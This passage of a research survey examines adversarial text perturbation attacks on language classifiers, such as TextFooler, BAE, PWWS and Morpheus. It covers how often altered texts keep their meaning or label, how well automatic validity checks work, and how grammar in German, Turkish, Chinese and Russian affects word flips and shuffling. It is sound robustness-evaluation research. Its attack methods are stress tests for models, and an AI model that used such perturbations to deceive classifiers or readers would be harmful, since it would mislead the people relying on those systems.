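*Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) needs only a single substitution to preserve meaning. It first rewrites a test sentence without trying to keep its meaning, then checks whether swapping one word for a synonym, such as "film" for "movie", changes the model's answer to the rewritten sentence. The swap has to preserve the meaning of the rewritten sentence, not that of the original. The method was tested on a model trained to resist such swaps. For about 96% of the test sentences, it found a rewritten sentence, with 1.3 words changed on average, on which a swap changed the model's answer.

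The design still depends on the synonym list. One printed example uses "bad" and "unhealthy" as synonyms in a sentence about a high school production of a musical, where the two words don't mean the same thing.

### Whether preserving the label is enough

For many tasks, a changed text is still a fair test if its correct label stays the same, even if its meaning shifts. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, TextFooler changes "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" in a scathing review. The wording is milder, but the review is still negative, so a classifier that now calls it positive has made a mistake. A judge using the standard of Morris or Hauser and colleagues might reject this text because its meaning has changed, and the tester would lose a fair test.

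The defence works less well when the answer depends on detail. Jin and colleagues point out that "a kid is running" follows from "a kid with red hat is running", but "a girl is running" does not. Replacing "kid" with "girl" would rarely matter in a film review. In translation or open-ended questions, almost any change in content can alter which outputs are correct.

Dyrmishi and colleagues used the weaker standard, under which an altered text is valid if readers give it the original's label. They ran nine word-based attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using three sets of reviews. They then surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 texts of up to 50 words. Readers gave the expected label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals.

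Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that readers would put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class. But readers also disagreed with the official label for 11.22% of the originals, so the attacks did not cause all of this. Suppose that readers make errors equally often on altered texts, and that the attacks reversed the true label in a share t of them. Then

0.8878 (1 − t) + 0.1122 t = 0.7186

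and t is about 22%. If the attacks instead made some texts so unclear that readers had to guess, the share of such texts would be about 44%. For TextFooler alone, the two calculations give 4% and 7%. For BAE they give 43% and 86%.

The next table sets these labels beside the ratings of meaning for the four attacks that appear in both studies.

| Attack | Source of substitutes | Single substitutions rated above 5 of 7 (Hauser and colleagues) | Meaning of the whole text, 1 to 4 (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Readers gave the expected label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
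|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | word embeddings | 24% | 2.47 | 85.9% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 13% | 2.09 | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 7% | 2.07 | 71.1% |
| BAE | BERT | 3% | 1.70 | 55.4% |

All three measures rank the attacks in the same order, which is good evidence that the ranking is real. The table also partly settles the disagreement over TextFooler. The texts it altered kept their label almost as often as unaltered ones did, as Jin and colleagues claimed, but raters gave them only middling scores for preserving meaning, as Morris and colleagues claimed. TextFooler is therefore a reasonable test for sentiment classifiers but a poor one for tasks that depend on exact content, while BAE's texts fail on both label and meaning.

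Two attacks can also get the same rating for meaning but differ in how often readers give their texts the expected label. The attack that Dyrmishi and colleagues call Kuleshov got the same meaning rating as PWWS, 2.09, but readers gave its texts the expected label 86.8% of the time.

Attacks produce invalid texts partly because the search selects for them. It keeps any version that makes the classifier change its answer, and a good classifier changes its answer when the correct answer changes. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which BAE replaced "bad" with "great" in "resembles a bad high school production of grease". The classifier switched to positive, which counted as a successful attack. As models improve, they make fewer real errors, so false successes like this one are likely to make up a growing share of the total.

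### Perturbation size and suspicion

Dyrmishi and colleagues showed readers texts with up to 40% of their words altered and found no significant correlation between the share of altered words and validity. This fits the earlier evidence that a review's verdict can depend on one word. However, texts with more altered words seemed less clear to readers, preserved less of the meaning and looked more computer-generated.

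Readers suspected a computer of altering 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. Among the altered texts, they suspected 86.8% of those whose meaning they found unclear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear.

How often people suspect that a text has been altered depends on how suspicion is measured. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a scale from 1 (certainly human) to 5 (certainly altered). Film reviews altered by four attacks averaged 2.42, and the originals averaged 2.05. If scores of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, people suspected 27% of the altered texts and 17% of the originals. If every score above 1 counts, the figures are 71% and 61%.

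With the lower cut-off, people suspected 69% of all the texts, including the originals. Tonni and colleagues note that this is closer to the 60.33% that Dyrmishi and colleagues found for altered texts. But the lower cut-off classes most human writing as suspicious, and the gap between altered and original texts is ten percentage points with either cut-off, compared with 39 in the earlier study. The two studies used different attacks, and one of Tonni and colleagues' attacks makes only typing errors.

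Altered text needs to avoid suspicion only if it has to convince a reader, as a fake review or a fraudulent email does. A test of how a model copes with bad spelling can use text that looks obviously damaged, since its meaning can still be clear.

### People as a filter

Testers can also use human judgement to discard invalid texts before testing a model. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a benchmark of altered texts for several language tasks, describes this process. Automatic filters first removed the 60% to 80% of candidates that fooled too few other models or had too many changed words. Human review then removed 30% to 40% of the rest because annotators disagreed about the label, and 20% to 30% because the label had changed.

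*Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) cites this benchmark for the claim that around 90% of altered texts either changed the meaning or divided the annotators. That figure seems to be the overall share of rejected candidates, which was close to 90% for most tasks and includes everything the automatic filters removed. Annotators rejected between about 44% and 70% of the texts they saw, depending on whether the last two percentages apply one after the other or to the same total. That is still a high rate, given that these texts had already passed a limit on the number of changed words.

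*Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* proposes a stricter rule, under which every annotator must rate a text 4 or 5 out of 5. The more annotators there are, the more good texts this rule rejects. If each annotator independently accepts a good text 90% of the time, five annotators will all accept it only 59% of the time. The texts that pass are reliable, but they over-represent uncontroversial changes.

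Automatic scores can differ sharply from people's judgments of the same texts. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an entry in a competition to fool text classifiers without changing the message. The automatic measure was BLEURT, a model trained to predict human ratings of how well one text matches another. Its scores were far higher than the manual ones. In manual checks, only 11% of the altered texts preserved the meaning. In the team's own analysis of a sample, about 15% of the successful changes preserved it fully.

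Part of the gap arises because the human annotators judged each text as a whole, so one altered sentence could fail a long text that had kept most of its content. That would be too strict for a task that depends only on the general topic, but in fact-checking the altered sentence may be the one that matters.

### Sentence similarity

The most common automatic check turns the original and altered texts into vectors and requires a minimum cosine similarity. Jin and colleagues found that the share of changed words explained 94% of the variation in this similarity for classification tasks and 97% for SNLI and MultiNLI. They take this as a sign that both measures are useful. The close relationship also suggests that the similarity score adds little to a simple count of changed words. Changing "good" to "bad" in a long sentence can reverse its meaning, but should lower the similarity very little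 because only one word changes.

Hauser and colleagues provide a direct test of whether a sentence similarity threshold protects meaning. BAE requires a similarity of at least 0.936 and BERT-Attack only 0.2, yet people rated BAE's substitutions worse, at 1.85 out of 7 compared with 2.55 for BERT-Attack's.

Across all 400 substitutions, people were more likely to accept those with a higher sentence similarity, so the measure is of some use. But requiring a high similarity does not make up for a poor source of candidate substitutions.

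Small changes can also add up, because the filter in TextFooler's published algorithm compares each candidate with the current version of the text, which may already contain substitutions. The minimum similarity is 0.878, an angle of about 29 degrees between the vectors. Two such steps in the same direction make about 57 degrees, a similarity of 0.54. On MR, the finished texts from attacks on BERT had an average similarity to the original of 0.65, well below the minimum for a single step. TFAdjusted's minimum of 0.98 is not directly comparable with these figures because it uses a different model to compute the vectors.

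### Synonym lists and word embeddings

Synonym lists often supply a word that matches the wrong sense of the original. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) measures how often this happens. In its example, "I highly recommend it", WordNet's synonym "commend" fits, but "urge" does not, because it matches the sense of "recommend" used when a travel agent recommends staying at home.

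Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 substitutions that PWWS made in 4,140 news items. Only 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense, and 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word. The result fits the ratings that Hauser and colleagues collected, in which people accepted 13% of PWWS's substitutions in context and 21% without context.

Candidates from embeddings or BERT include even fewer listed synonyms. The table shows the average makeup of a list of 30 candidates for one word.

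| Source of candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, other sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings adjusted for synonyms | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Chiang and Lee treat the "other words" as invalid. This is probably too strict, since a word can fit without being in WordNet's list of synonyms, and the program that identified the sense of each word can make mistakes. Still, probably few of the 27 to 29 other words would preserve the meaning.

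A search tries many lists, so it can find antonyms even though they look rare in the table. PWWS changed 6.4 words per text on average, and for that many words BERT's lists would contain between 0.4 and 0.6 antonyms. In a sentiment task, an antonym tends to change the classifier's answer, so the search is likely to pick it. The table may also undercount antonyms because it includes only those listed in WordNet, which may list "good" as an antonym of "bad" but not "great".

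The adjusted embeddings move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. Filtering word substitutions by their similarity in these embeddings is the most effective single check in these studies. When Hauser and colleagues added a minimum word similarity of 0.5 to the attacks that lacked one, success rates on news items fell from 65% to 16% for PWWS, from 79% to 21% for BERT-Attack and from 14% to 0.3% for BAE.

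Some substitutions that reverse the meaning still pass at that level. Among the TextFooler outputs that Morris and colleagues print, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable" and "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals". TextFooler never replaces very common words, so it should leave "not" in place, but words such as "hardly" can also negate a statement. Both of these attacks failed when the minimum was raised to 0.90.

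### Grammar checkers and perplexity

A grammar checker ignores content and also misses many errors. LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, while readers who saw both versions reported new errors in 40.6%. Chiang and Lee found that LanguageTool misses most wrong verb forms. Morris and colleagues report that it has trouble with the MR dataset, where all the text is in lower case. Their figure of zero new errors for TFAdjusted therefore means only that LanguageTool detected none.

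Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that, surprisingly, readers are less suspicious of altered texts with grammar errors (44.6%) than of those without (73.0%). These two figures may be swapped. The questionnaire asked whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" means that it has no errors.

The paper's other figures also suggest that the answers are reversed. Readers supposedly found errors in 23.7% of BERT-Attack's texts and 53.8% of those from CLARE, another attack based on a language model. When they also saw the originals, they reported new errors in 55.4% of BERT-Attack's texts and only 16.4% of CLARE's. Across the nine attacks, the two sets of figures have a correlation of about −0.9, but it should be positive, because texts with more new errors should contain more errors overall. Switching the answers back removes the contradiction and makes ungrammatical texts the more suspicious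 ones, as expected.

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. It is e raised to the power of the NLL, so an NLL of 3.92 corresponds to a perplexity of about 50. Zhang and colleagues use GPT-2's perplexity to check that their sentences sound natural. This check can detect odd wording such as "a naughty high school production of lubrication", which GeneticAttack produced from "a bad high school production of grease".

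Perplexity depends only on the altered text, so it can't show whether the meaning has changed. For example, "A great high school production" is ordinary English even if the original said "bad" instead of "great". Perplexity is especially weak against attacks such as BAE, which choose words because a language model assigns them high probability. It also penalises harmless typing errors.

### Trained metrics and language models as judges

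Other automatic measures compare the two texts directly. Tonni and colleagues calculated several for the same attacks. The averages for TextFooler and BAE are useful for testing whether these measures agree with people, who rate TextFooler much higher than BAE for preserving meaning.

| Measure | How it works | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | counts shared sequences of words | 0.827 | 0.838 |
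| BERTScore | compares BERT's vectors for the words | 0.986 | 0.984 |
| MeaningBERT | trained to rate preservation of meaning | 0.877 | 0.875 |
| BLEURT | trained to predict human ratings | 0.448 | 0.159 |

Only BLEURT separates the two attacks clearly, and BLEU ranks them in the wrong order. But BLEURT's lowest average score, 0.126, was for an attack that makes typing errors such as "gaced" for "graced". Readers can usually work out the intended word, so filtering by BLEURT would discard many valid texts.

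None of these measures can replace human suspicion scores. Their correlations with those scores ranged from −0.14 to 0.02, so each measure explains less than 2% of the variation.

Testers can also use a language model as a judge by describing the task to it in words. Tonni and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Chiang and Lee in which ChatGPT rated human-written texts above altered ones for fluency and preservation of meaning. A filter has to decide whether one particular text is valid, which is harder than ranking two groups of texts correctly.

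Tonni and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how suspicious texts seemed from 1 to 5, with three worked examples in the prompt. Its scores were better at separating altered texts from originals than at predicting human ratings. They helped as one input to a trained predictor, whose best version reached a correlation of 0.515 with the human ratings. The experiment concerned suspicion and used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so it is weak evidence about how well current models judge meaning.

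A language model used as a judge may also share the weaknesses of the model under test. If neither detects a flipped negation, the judge marks the altered text as having the same meaning, and the test counts the tested model's unchanged answer as correct even though it is now wrong.

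## How grammar decides whether a flipped sentence is valid

The studies of human judgement above used English texts. English shows who does what mainly through word order and has few word endings, so a tester can often replace a noun without changing the rest of the sentence. In other languages, the same operation can reverse the meaning, break the grammar or have no effect.

### Who bites whom

The German sentence "Der Hund beißt den Mann" means "The dog bites the man". *Der* and *den* both mean "the", but they differ because German marks case, a noun's role in the sentence. With a masculine singular noun, *der* indicates the subject and *den* the direct object. A Dartmouth guide to German word order notes that "Den Mann beißt der Hund" also means "The dog bites the man". According to the LibreTexts chapter *Word Order*, German readers notice the order of the words but look at the articles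 first.

The table applies the same three operations to both languages.

| Operation | German | Who bites | English | Who bites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Der Hund beißt den Mann | the dog | The dog bites the man | the dog |
| Exchange the articles | Den Hund beißt der Mann | the man | The dog bites the man | the dog |
| Exchange the nouns | Der Mann beißt den Hund | the man | The man bites the dog | the man |
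| Exchange the whole phrases | Den Mann beißt der Hund | the dog | The man bites the dog | the man |

Swapping the two articles in "The man bites the dog" changes nothing, because both are "the". In the German version, "Der Mann beißt den Hund", the same swap changes two letters and produces "Den Mann beißt der Hund", which means that the dog bites the man. This is an ordinary German sentence, and Dartmouth lists it beside the original. Swapping the whole phrases, article and noun together, reverses the meaning in English but keeps it in German, where "Den Hund beißt der Mann" still means that the man bites the dog.

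Neither edit distance nor a grammar checker identifies the reversal, as with "good" and "bad" in the English film reviews. Ignoring capital letters, the German change that preserves the meaning has an edit distance of four words, while the one that reverses it has a distance of two, and both results are correct German. Flipping only the second article gives "Der Hund beißt der Mann", which is ungrammatical because it has two subjects and no object.

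Phrases in a German statement can move only if the verb stays in second place, so "Den Mann der Hund beißt" is wrong. Putting "den Mann" first also changes the emphasis, which could matter for translation but not for sorting texts by topic.

Whether the move preserves meaning also depends on the gender of the nouns, so a tester needs to know each noun's gender before moving phrases in German. Feminine nouns have the article *die* both as subject and as object. "Die Frau sieht die Katze" means "The woman sees the cat". The same exchange of phrases gives "Die Katze sieht die Frau", which most readers would take to mean that the cat sees the woman.

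### Agreement

Agreement means that words which belong together must match, for instance in gender, number or case. German has two common words for "car", the neuter *Auto* and the masculine *Wagen*, so "I have a red car" can be "Ich habe ein rotes Auto" or "Ich habe einen roten Wagen". A tester who flips only the noun in the first sentence gets "Ich habe ein rotes Wagen". Any German speaker would understand it, but it contains two agreement errors.

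Replacing this one word correctly takes three flips in a sentence of five words. A tester who allows only one flip per sentence will test synonyms and grammar errors together, and won't know which caused a change in the output. One possible control is to keep *Auto* and give it the masculine forms, "Ich habe einen roten Auto", which has the same kind of error without the synonym.

An agreement error usually leaves the meaning clear, as in "The film were good." In German, though, sometimes only the verb form shows who does what. "Die Katzen sieht die Frau" means "The woman sees the cats". The articles don't identify the subject, but *sieht* (sees) is singular, so the subject must be the woman. Flipping *sieht* to the plural *sehen* reverses the roles. The result, "Die Katzen sehen die Frau", is also correct German, but it means "The cats see the woman".

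### Several meanings in one word

Inflection changes a word's form to express features such as tense, number or case. Turkish expresses much more in a single word than English does. *Geldi* means "he, she or it came" and consists of *gel* (come) and *-di* (past). Adding the negative *-me-* gives *gelmedi*, "did not come". Changing one letter of *gelmedi* gives *gelmeli*, "should come".

Many attacks on English text leave very common words unchanged, including "not". This rule doesn't preserve negation in Turkish, because the negation is inside the verb. Requiring either the same part of speech or the same root wouldn't prevent a change from *gelmedi* ("did not come") to *geldi* ("came"), since both are verbs with the same root.

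Chinese is close to the opposite extreme, because no ending or article marks who does what to whom. Only word order distinguishes "狗咬人" (*gǒu yǎo rén*, dog bite person), which means that a dog bites a person, from "人咬狗" (*rén yǎo gǒu*), which means that a person bites a dog. Negation is a separate word, as in "他没来" (*tā méi lái*, "he didn't come"). Chinese nouns and verbs don't change form to agree with each other, so replacing a noun causes fewer grammar errors than in German. It can still cause some, because the measure word used when counting depends on the noun. One dog is "一只狗" (*yì zhī gǒu*), but one horse is "一匹马" (*yì pǐ mǎ*).

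In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026) replaced every word in a sample of sentences with its dictionary form, so that "books" became "book". This changed 0.7% of the words in Chinese, 19% in English, 34% in German, 35% in Spanish and 56% in Russian. Applying the same operation to all five languages therefore produces very different flip rates.

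### One character, another word

The effect of flipping a character depends on the script. A random letter in a long English word usually produces a misspelling that readers can repair. In Chinese, a single character is often a whole word, and a common character put in its place has its own meaning. For example, "他买了房子" (*tā mǎi le fángzi*) means "he bought a house". Replacing 买 (*mǎi*, buy) with the similar-looking 卖 (*mài*, sell) changes it to "he sold a house", which contains no error for a reader or a spelling checker to find.

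The same character flip rate also changes fewer words in Chinese than in English. A rate of 5% changes about 23% of five-letter English words, but only 5% of one-character Chinese words and about 10% of two-character ones. However, each change to a Chinese word is more likely to change the meaning.

Diacritics, the marks added to letters, cause a similar problem in some alphabets. In Vietnamese, *bán* means "sell", *bàn* means "table" and *bạn* means "friend". In Spanish, *hablo* means "I speak" and *habló* means "he or she spoke", so one accent changes both the person and the tense. Readers can often restore missing accents from the context. A test that removes them is valid only where the context makes the intended word clear, so a tester has to check each sentence.

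### When an unchanged answer is a failure

Robustness tests usually reward a model for keeping its answer when the input changes. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) examined a case in which keeping the answer is suspicious. They trained several models on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They then made 100 shuffled versions of each pair, moving every word in both sentences from its original place.

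In one test pair, boats lie within feet of some bars and restaurants in the first sentence, and there are boats close to bars and restaurants in the second. The second sentence follows from the first. After shuffling, the second sentence read "bars restaurants are There and to close boats", and the first was just as disordered. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, still classified the second as following from the first.

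In the paper's best-known result, RoBERTa gave the original's correct label to at least one shuffled version of 98.7% of the pairs, compared with an accuracy of 90.6% on normal text. The 98.7% figure means little by itself, because a model that guessed among three labels would almost certainly pick the correct one at least once in 100 attempts, and so would score practically 100%.

The average is more informative. When RoBERTa labelled the normal text correctly, it gave the same label to an average of 70.7% of the shuffled versions. Including the pairs it originally got wrong, its accuracy on shuffled text was about 67%, twice what guessing would achieve. The models also gave these answers with high confidence. On a Chinese dataset, RoBERTa kept the correct label for 72.6% of the shuffled versions, even though word order matters greatly in Chinese.

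Whether an unchanged answer is wrong depends on what the shuffled text means. Suppose the first sentence is "The dog bites the man" and the second is "A dog bites a man". If the first becomes "The man bites the dog", the second no longer follows, and a model that keeps its answer has made an error. When a shuffled text has no recoverable meaning, Sinha and colleagues argue that the task is undefined, so a model should answer "neither" or be unsure. But a reader can still guess the meaning of some jumbled sentences, including the one about the boats, and a model can reasonably keep its answer for those.

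If every unchanged answer counted as a success, a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, would get a perfect robustness score. InferSent, an older model that is only 65.8% accurate on normal text, would count as more robust than RoBERTa because it kept 84.2% of its correct answers after shuffling.

Sinha and colleagues also gave two experts on the task, one of them a linguist, 200 shuffled pairs that the researchers had selected because RoBERTa labelled them correctly. The experts labelled 58% and 38% correctly. A fairer comparison uses pairs that RoBERTa had also solved in their normal order. On those, RoBERTa averaged 70.7% and the experts scored 65% and 41%, with margins of about ten points. The model clearly did better than the second expert, but its lead over the first is within the margin of error.

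The paper tested one remedy, training RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled text. The model's accuracy on normal text stayed at 91%, and the share of pairs for which it labeled at least one shuffled version correctly fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. Sinha and colleagues see room for improvement because the figure is not close to zero, but a model that gives every shuffled pair the same label will be right about a third of the time. It could score near zero only by systematically avoiding the correct label.

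*Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) avoids this problem by adding a label for invalid input. Half of the training examples have shuffled words and carry that label, and the trained models reject most shuffled texts. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska similarly define robustness using an ideal solver that answers every suitable text correctly and rejects the rest.

Automatically labeling flipped sentences invalid would be risky in a language with free word order. In the Russian sentence "Собака кусает человека" (*sobaka kusaet cheloveka*, "The dog bites the man"), the noun endings mark the subject and the object, so all six orders of the three words are possible sentences in which the dog bites the man. A model trained to reject shuffled text could learn to reject these sentences.

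### Local and global order

Unlike shuffling words, shuffling letters destroys the words themselves. Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) measured the effects of the two separately in *Local Structure Matters Most*. They call the order of neighbouring characters local structure and the position of characters in the whole text global structure.

Their local measure, chrF-2, compares the pairs of neighbouring characters in the two texts, counting spaces. For texts of equal length it is simply the share of pairs that both contain. Their global measure is the index displacement count (IDC). If a text has k characters and character j moves from position p(j) to position p′(j), then

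IDC = (1/k²) Σ |p′(j) − p(j)|

An IDC of 0.3 means that characters moved by an average of 30% of the text's length. Reversing a text gives an IDC of about 0.5. Shuffling the words of "The scholar is typesetting." to get "scholar typesetting is The." gives a chrF-2 of 0.92 and an IDC of 0.29. Swapping neighbouring letters to get "heT cshlori sa typeesttnig." gives a chrF-2 of 0.32 and an IDC of 0.04.

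Clouâtre and colleagues altered the English tasks of the GLUE benchmark in about 50 ways and tested models of several designs. Scores fell as chrF-2 fell but were only weakly related to IDC. Shuffling all the word pieces in a text lowered scores about as much as swapping 10% of the letters with their neighbours. The pattern also held for models that read single characters, so broken tokens can't fully explain it.

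Like edit distance, neither measure tracks meaning. These are their values for the sentences about the dog and the man, without full stops and ignoring capital letters for the IDC.

| Change | chrF-2 | IDC | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, articles exchanged | 1.00 | 0.17 | reversed |
| German, phrases exchanged | 0.95 | 0.45 | same |
| English, phrases exchanged | 0.95 | 0.44 | reversed |

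The German article exchange gets a perfect local score because both versions contain the same pairs of characters. The harmless German move and the English reversal are almost indistinguishable by such measures. The measures can predict how much a model's score will fall on a set of tasks, but a tester can't use them to identify which altered sentences are valid.

Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2022), in *Local Structure Matters Most in Most Languages*, repeated the study on eight tasks in more than 120 languages. They trained three multilingual models on normal English examples and tested them on text in the other languages, altered in 43 ways. For the sentence-matching tasks, they used the models without this training. Local structure again predicted the scores much better than global structure.

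One exception was PAWS-X, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, in seven languages. It includes pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning, like the two English sentences about the dog. Word order matters in this test, and moving words lowered the scores even when the words stayed intact.

Local structure was a weaker predictor, though still a good one, for languages written in Chinese characters. Clouâtre and colleagues suggest that this is because a Chinese character keeps its meaning wherever it is placed. Shuffling characters can turn the English word "water" into "rtawe", but it can't break up the single Chinese character for water.

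The large number of languages comes from a single task, Tatoeba, which covers 122. None of the other seven tasks covers more than 15. In Tatoeba, a model must find a sentence's translation among 100 to 1,000 candidates, and the words alone will often identify the right one. The study is therefore good evidence that models can solve many tasks without word order in many languages, but it doesn't show that word order is unimportant to meaning in those languages.

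### Shuffled words and missing endings

Feldman and colleagues chose a task that depends more on grammar. They hid one content word in each sentence and measured how often a model recovered that exact word. The table gives the percentages for XLM-R, a multilingual model, on about 300 sentences per language. In the third column of figures, only content words, such as nouns and verbs, swap places. In the fourth, each head swaps places with one of its dependents, such as a verb with its subject.

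| Language | Normal text | Dictionary forms | Content words shuffled | Heads exchanged | All words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 32.5 | 33.3 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 2.5 |
| English | 30.3 | 21.8 | 16.6 | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| German | 33.8 | 15.0 | 19.5 | 16.8 | 1.3 |
| Spanish | 33.8 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| Russian | 29.3 | 12.6 | 14.7 | 7.8 | 1.3 |

Shuffling all the words severely hurt performance in every language, while the studies by Clouâtre and colleagues and by Sinha and colleagues found mild effects. The results probably differ because the tasks do. A reader may be able to tell from jumbled words that a text is about boats and restaurants, but recovering one missing word exactly requires knowing its place in the sentence.

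Russian case endings did not protect the model from the effects of shuffling, but it may still use them. A random shuffle does more than reorder phrases. It also separates articles and adjectives from their nouns and mixes the parts of different clauses, so a human reader might fail too. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their shuffles destroy both a sentence's word order and its grammatical correctness, and they did not test people. Testing whether models understand case would require grammatical reorderings, such as the German "Den Mann beißt der Hund".

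When heads changed places, accuracy fell by a relative 50% in German and 74% in English. Feldman and colleagues suggest that German endings and function words limit the loss. But fewer words also moved in German, 34% compared with 46% in English. For each percentage point of words moved, the relative loss was about 1.5 points in German and 1.6 in English, so most of German's apparent advantage disappears.

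The dictionary forms caused the largest losses in German and Russian and none in Chinese, roughly in line with how many words they changed. The model also had to predict the dictionary form of the hidden word, so the loss reflects both the damaged context and the unusual answer. Turkish could hardly be tested, because the procedure excluded any word that the tokenizer split into more than six pieces, which ruled out many Turkish words, and because accuracy was close to zero even on normal text.

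The tokenizer and the training data also affect such comparisons between languages. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a review, attributes many apparent effects of rich inflection to poor tokenization, a small share of the vocabulary and too little training text. Both models in Feldman and colleagues' study date from before 2021, so the results may not apply to current models.

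### Flips that follow a grammatical rule

Flips can also target a grammatical feature. *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) investigates how models cope with English written by second-language speakers or in dialects such as African American Vernacular English. Its attack, Morpheus, changes only the inflection of words.

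Morpheus tries the other forms of each noun, verb and adjective in a sentence, usually fewer than five per word in English. It keeps the form that raises the model's loss most and stops once the model fails completely. A word has to keep its part of speech, so "duck" as a noun can become "ducks" but not "ducked". In one example, "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" became "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" The model had correctly answered 2018 to the original question but found no answer to the changed one.

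The table compares the attack with random inflections. The first two rows cover questions about Wikipedia passages, scored by how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one. The last row covers English-to-French translation, scored with BLEU.

| Model | Normal text | Random inflections | Morpheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 81.2 | 74.1 | 57.5 |
| SpanBERT | 88.5 | 84.9 | 69.5 |
| Transformer-big | 43.2 | 30.4 | 20.6 |

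Random inflections account for a fifth to a third of the attack's damage on the questions and more than half on translation. Some of the translation loss may not reflect errors. If "struck" becomes "strikes", a faithful French translation should change tense too, but BLEU still compares that translation with one of the original sentence.

Tan and colleagues asked people to rate 130 altered texts from each dataset, all of which had badly hurt a model's performance. The raters judged 92% of them at least somewhat likely to mean the same as the original. Native speakers of American English were stricter, giving this verdict for 84% of the questions and 89% of the news sentences, and they thought a native speaker could have written only 12% of the questions. These are good results for an attack, and they suggest that most of the model failures it causes are real.

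The method relies on the claim that a word keeps its general meaning if its root stays the same. This works for English because English inflection expresses little beyond number, tense and comparison. It would fail in Turkish, where *geldi* ("came") and *gelmedi* ("did not come") have the same root. In Russian, changing two noun endings turns *sobaka kusaet cheloveka* ("the dog bites the man") into *sobaku kusaet chelovek* ("the man bites the dog"). A version for these languages would have to keep negation and case unchanged and vary only the other features.

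Fine-tuning SpanBERT for one more pass through the training data, with randomly inflected copies added, made it more robust. It scored 82.8 against a new Morpheus attack, though its score on normal text fell by 1.7 points. *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors* (2025) later used the same kind of error to test translation from English and French, and reports that this kind of fine-tuning makes a model's internal representation of a wrongly inflected word more like that of the correct word.

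Other rules change several words together to preserve the meaning. *FLUKE* (2025), a set of tests for many levels of language, includes a change from active to passive, which would turn "The dog bites the man" into "The man is bitten by the dog". The nouns swap places, as in the English reversal above, but the new verb form and "by" show that the dog is still the one biting.

### Tools that few languages have

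These methods depend on software built for the grammar of the language being tested. Few of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have a synonym list on the scale of the English WordNet, and few have a grammar checker. LemmInflect, which supplies Morpheus with word forms, handles only English.

*Dependency Parsing Across the Resource Spectrum* (2026) covers languages including Xhosa and reports that many of them still have no reliable lemmatizer, a basic tool that finds a word's dictionary form. Feldman and colleagues did not need one because they used sentences already annotated with dictionary forms and grammatical analyses. These annotations make the alterations more reliable but limit the test to languages and texts that have them.

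Programs that generate inflected forms can be trained on small amounts of data, but the results vary widely by language. In one set of tests in *Improving Low-Resource Morphological Inflection via Self-Supervised Objectives* (2025), the best methods scored 79.7 for Danish, 69.4 for Russian, 38.4 for Finnish and 18.5 for Hebrew. A weak generator would fill a robustness test with words that don't exist, so the test would measure how the language model responds to misspellings instead of to changes in inflection.

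A large language model could supply the forms instead, but only if it knows the language's inflection well. *MORFES* (2026) tests this for Modern Greek by giving a model the dictionary form of a noun, verb or adjective and a list of features, such as case or tense, and asking for the correct form. It predicts that the skill depends more on the amount and quality of Greek training data than on the tokenizer alone. If so, models will generate forms least reliably in the languages that also lack conventional tools.

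Clouâtre and colleagues covered 120 languages by shuffling characters and word pieces, because even shuffling whole words requires a program to find where words begin and end. Their method works in almost any script but ignores case, agreement and negation. Morpheus accounts for inflection, but its original version works for only one language.

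## Typing errors and real mistakes across languages

Tests with typing errors need only a keyboard layout or a list of misspellings, so they can cover more languages than tests based on inflection. The errors come either from a program that imitates typing or from real mistakes in people's writing.

### What real and simulated errors can show

Simulated errors, like random flips, let the tester set the kind and amount of noise. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) value simulated errors because they are controllable and easy to interpret, but warn that they can differ greatly from the mistakes people make.

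Real errors come from sources such as learners' essays, web discussions and the edit histories of online encyclopedias. If someone has corrected the text, the tester knows what the writer intended. A useful model should respond to what the writer meant, so the correct answer for the corrected text also applies to the original. This only partly settles the question of meaning, because an error can hide the intended meaning from every reader. If a writer types "The train leaves at 9" instead of "at 8" and later corrects it, the correction shows the intended time, but no model could work it out from the original sentence.

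The tester also can't control how often real errors occur or what kind they are. MTNT, a collection of Reddit posts with professional translations, has spelling errors in an estimated 2.18% of its English words. It has no corrected version, so a bad translation could be due to slang or an unfamiliar topic instead of a misspelling.

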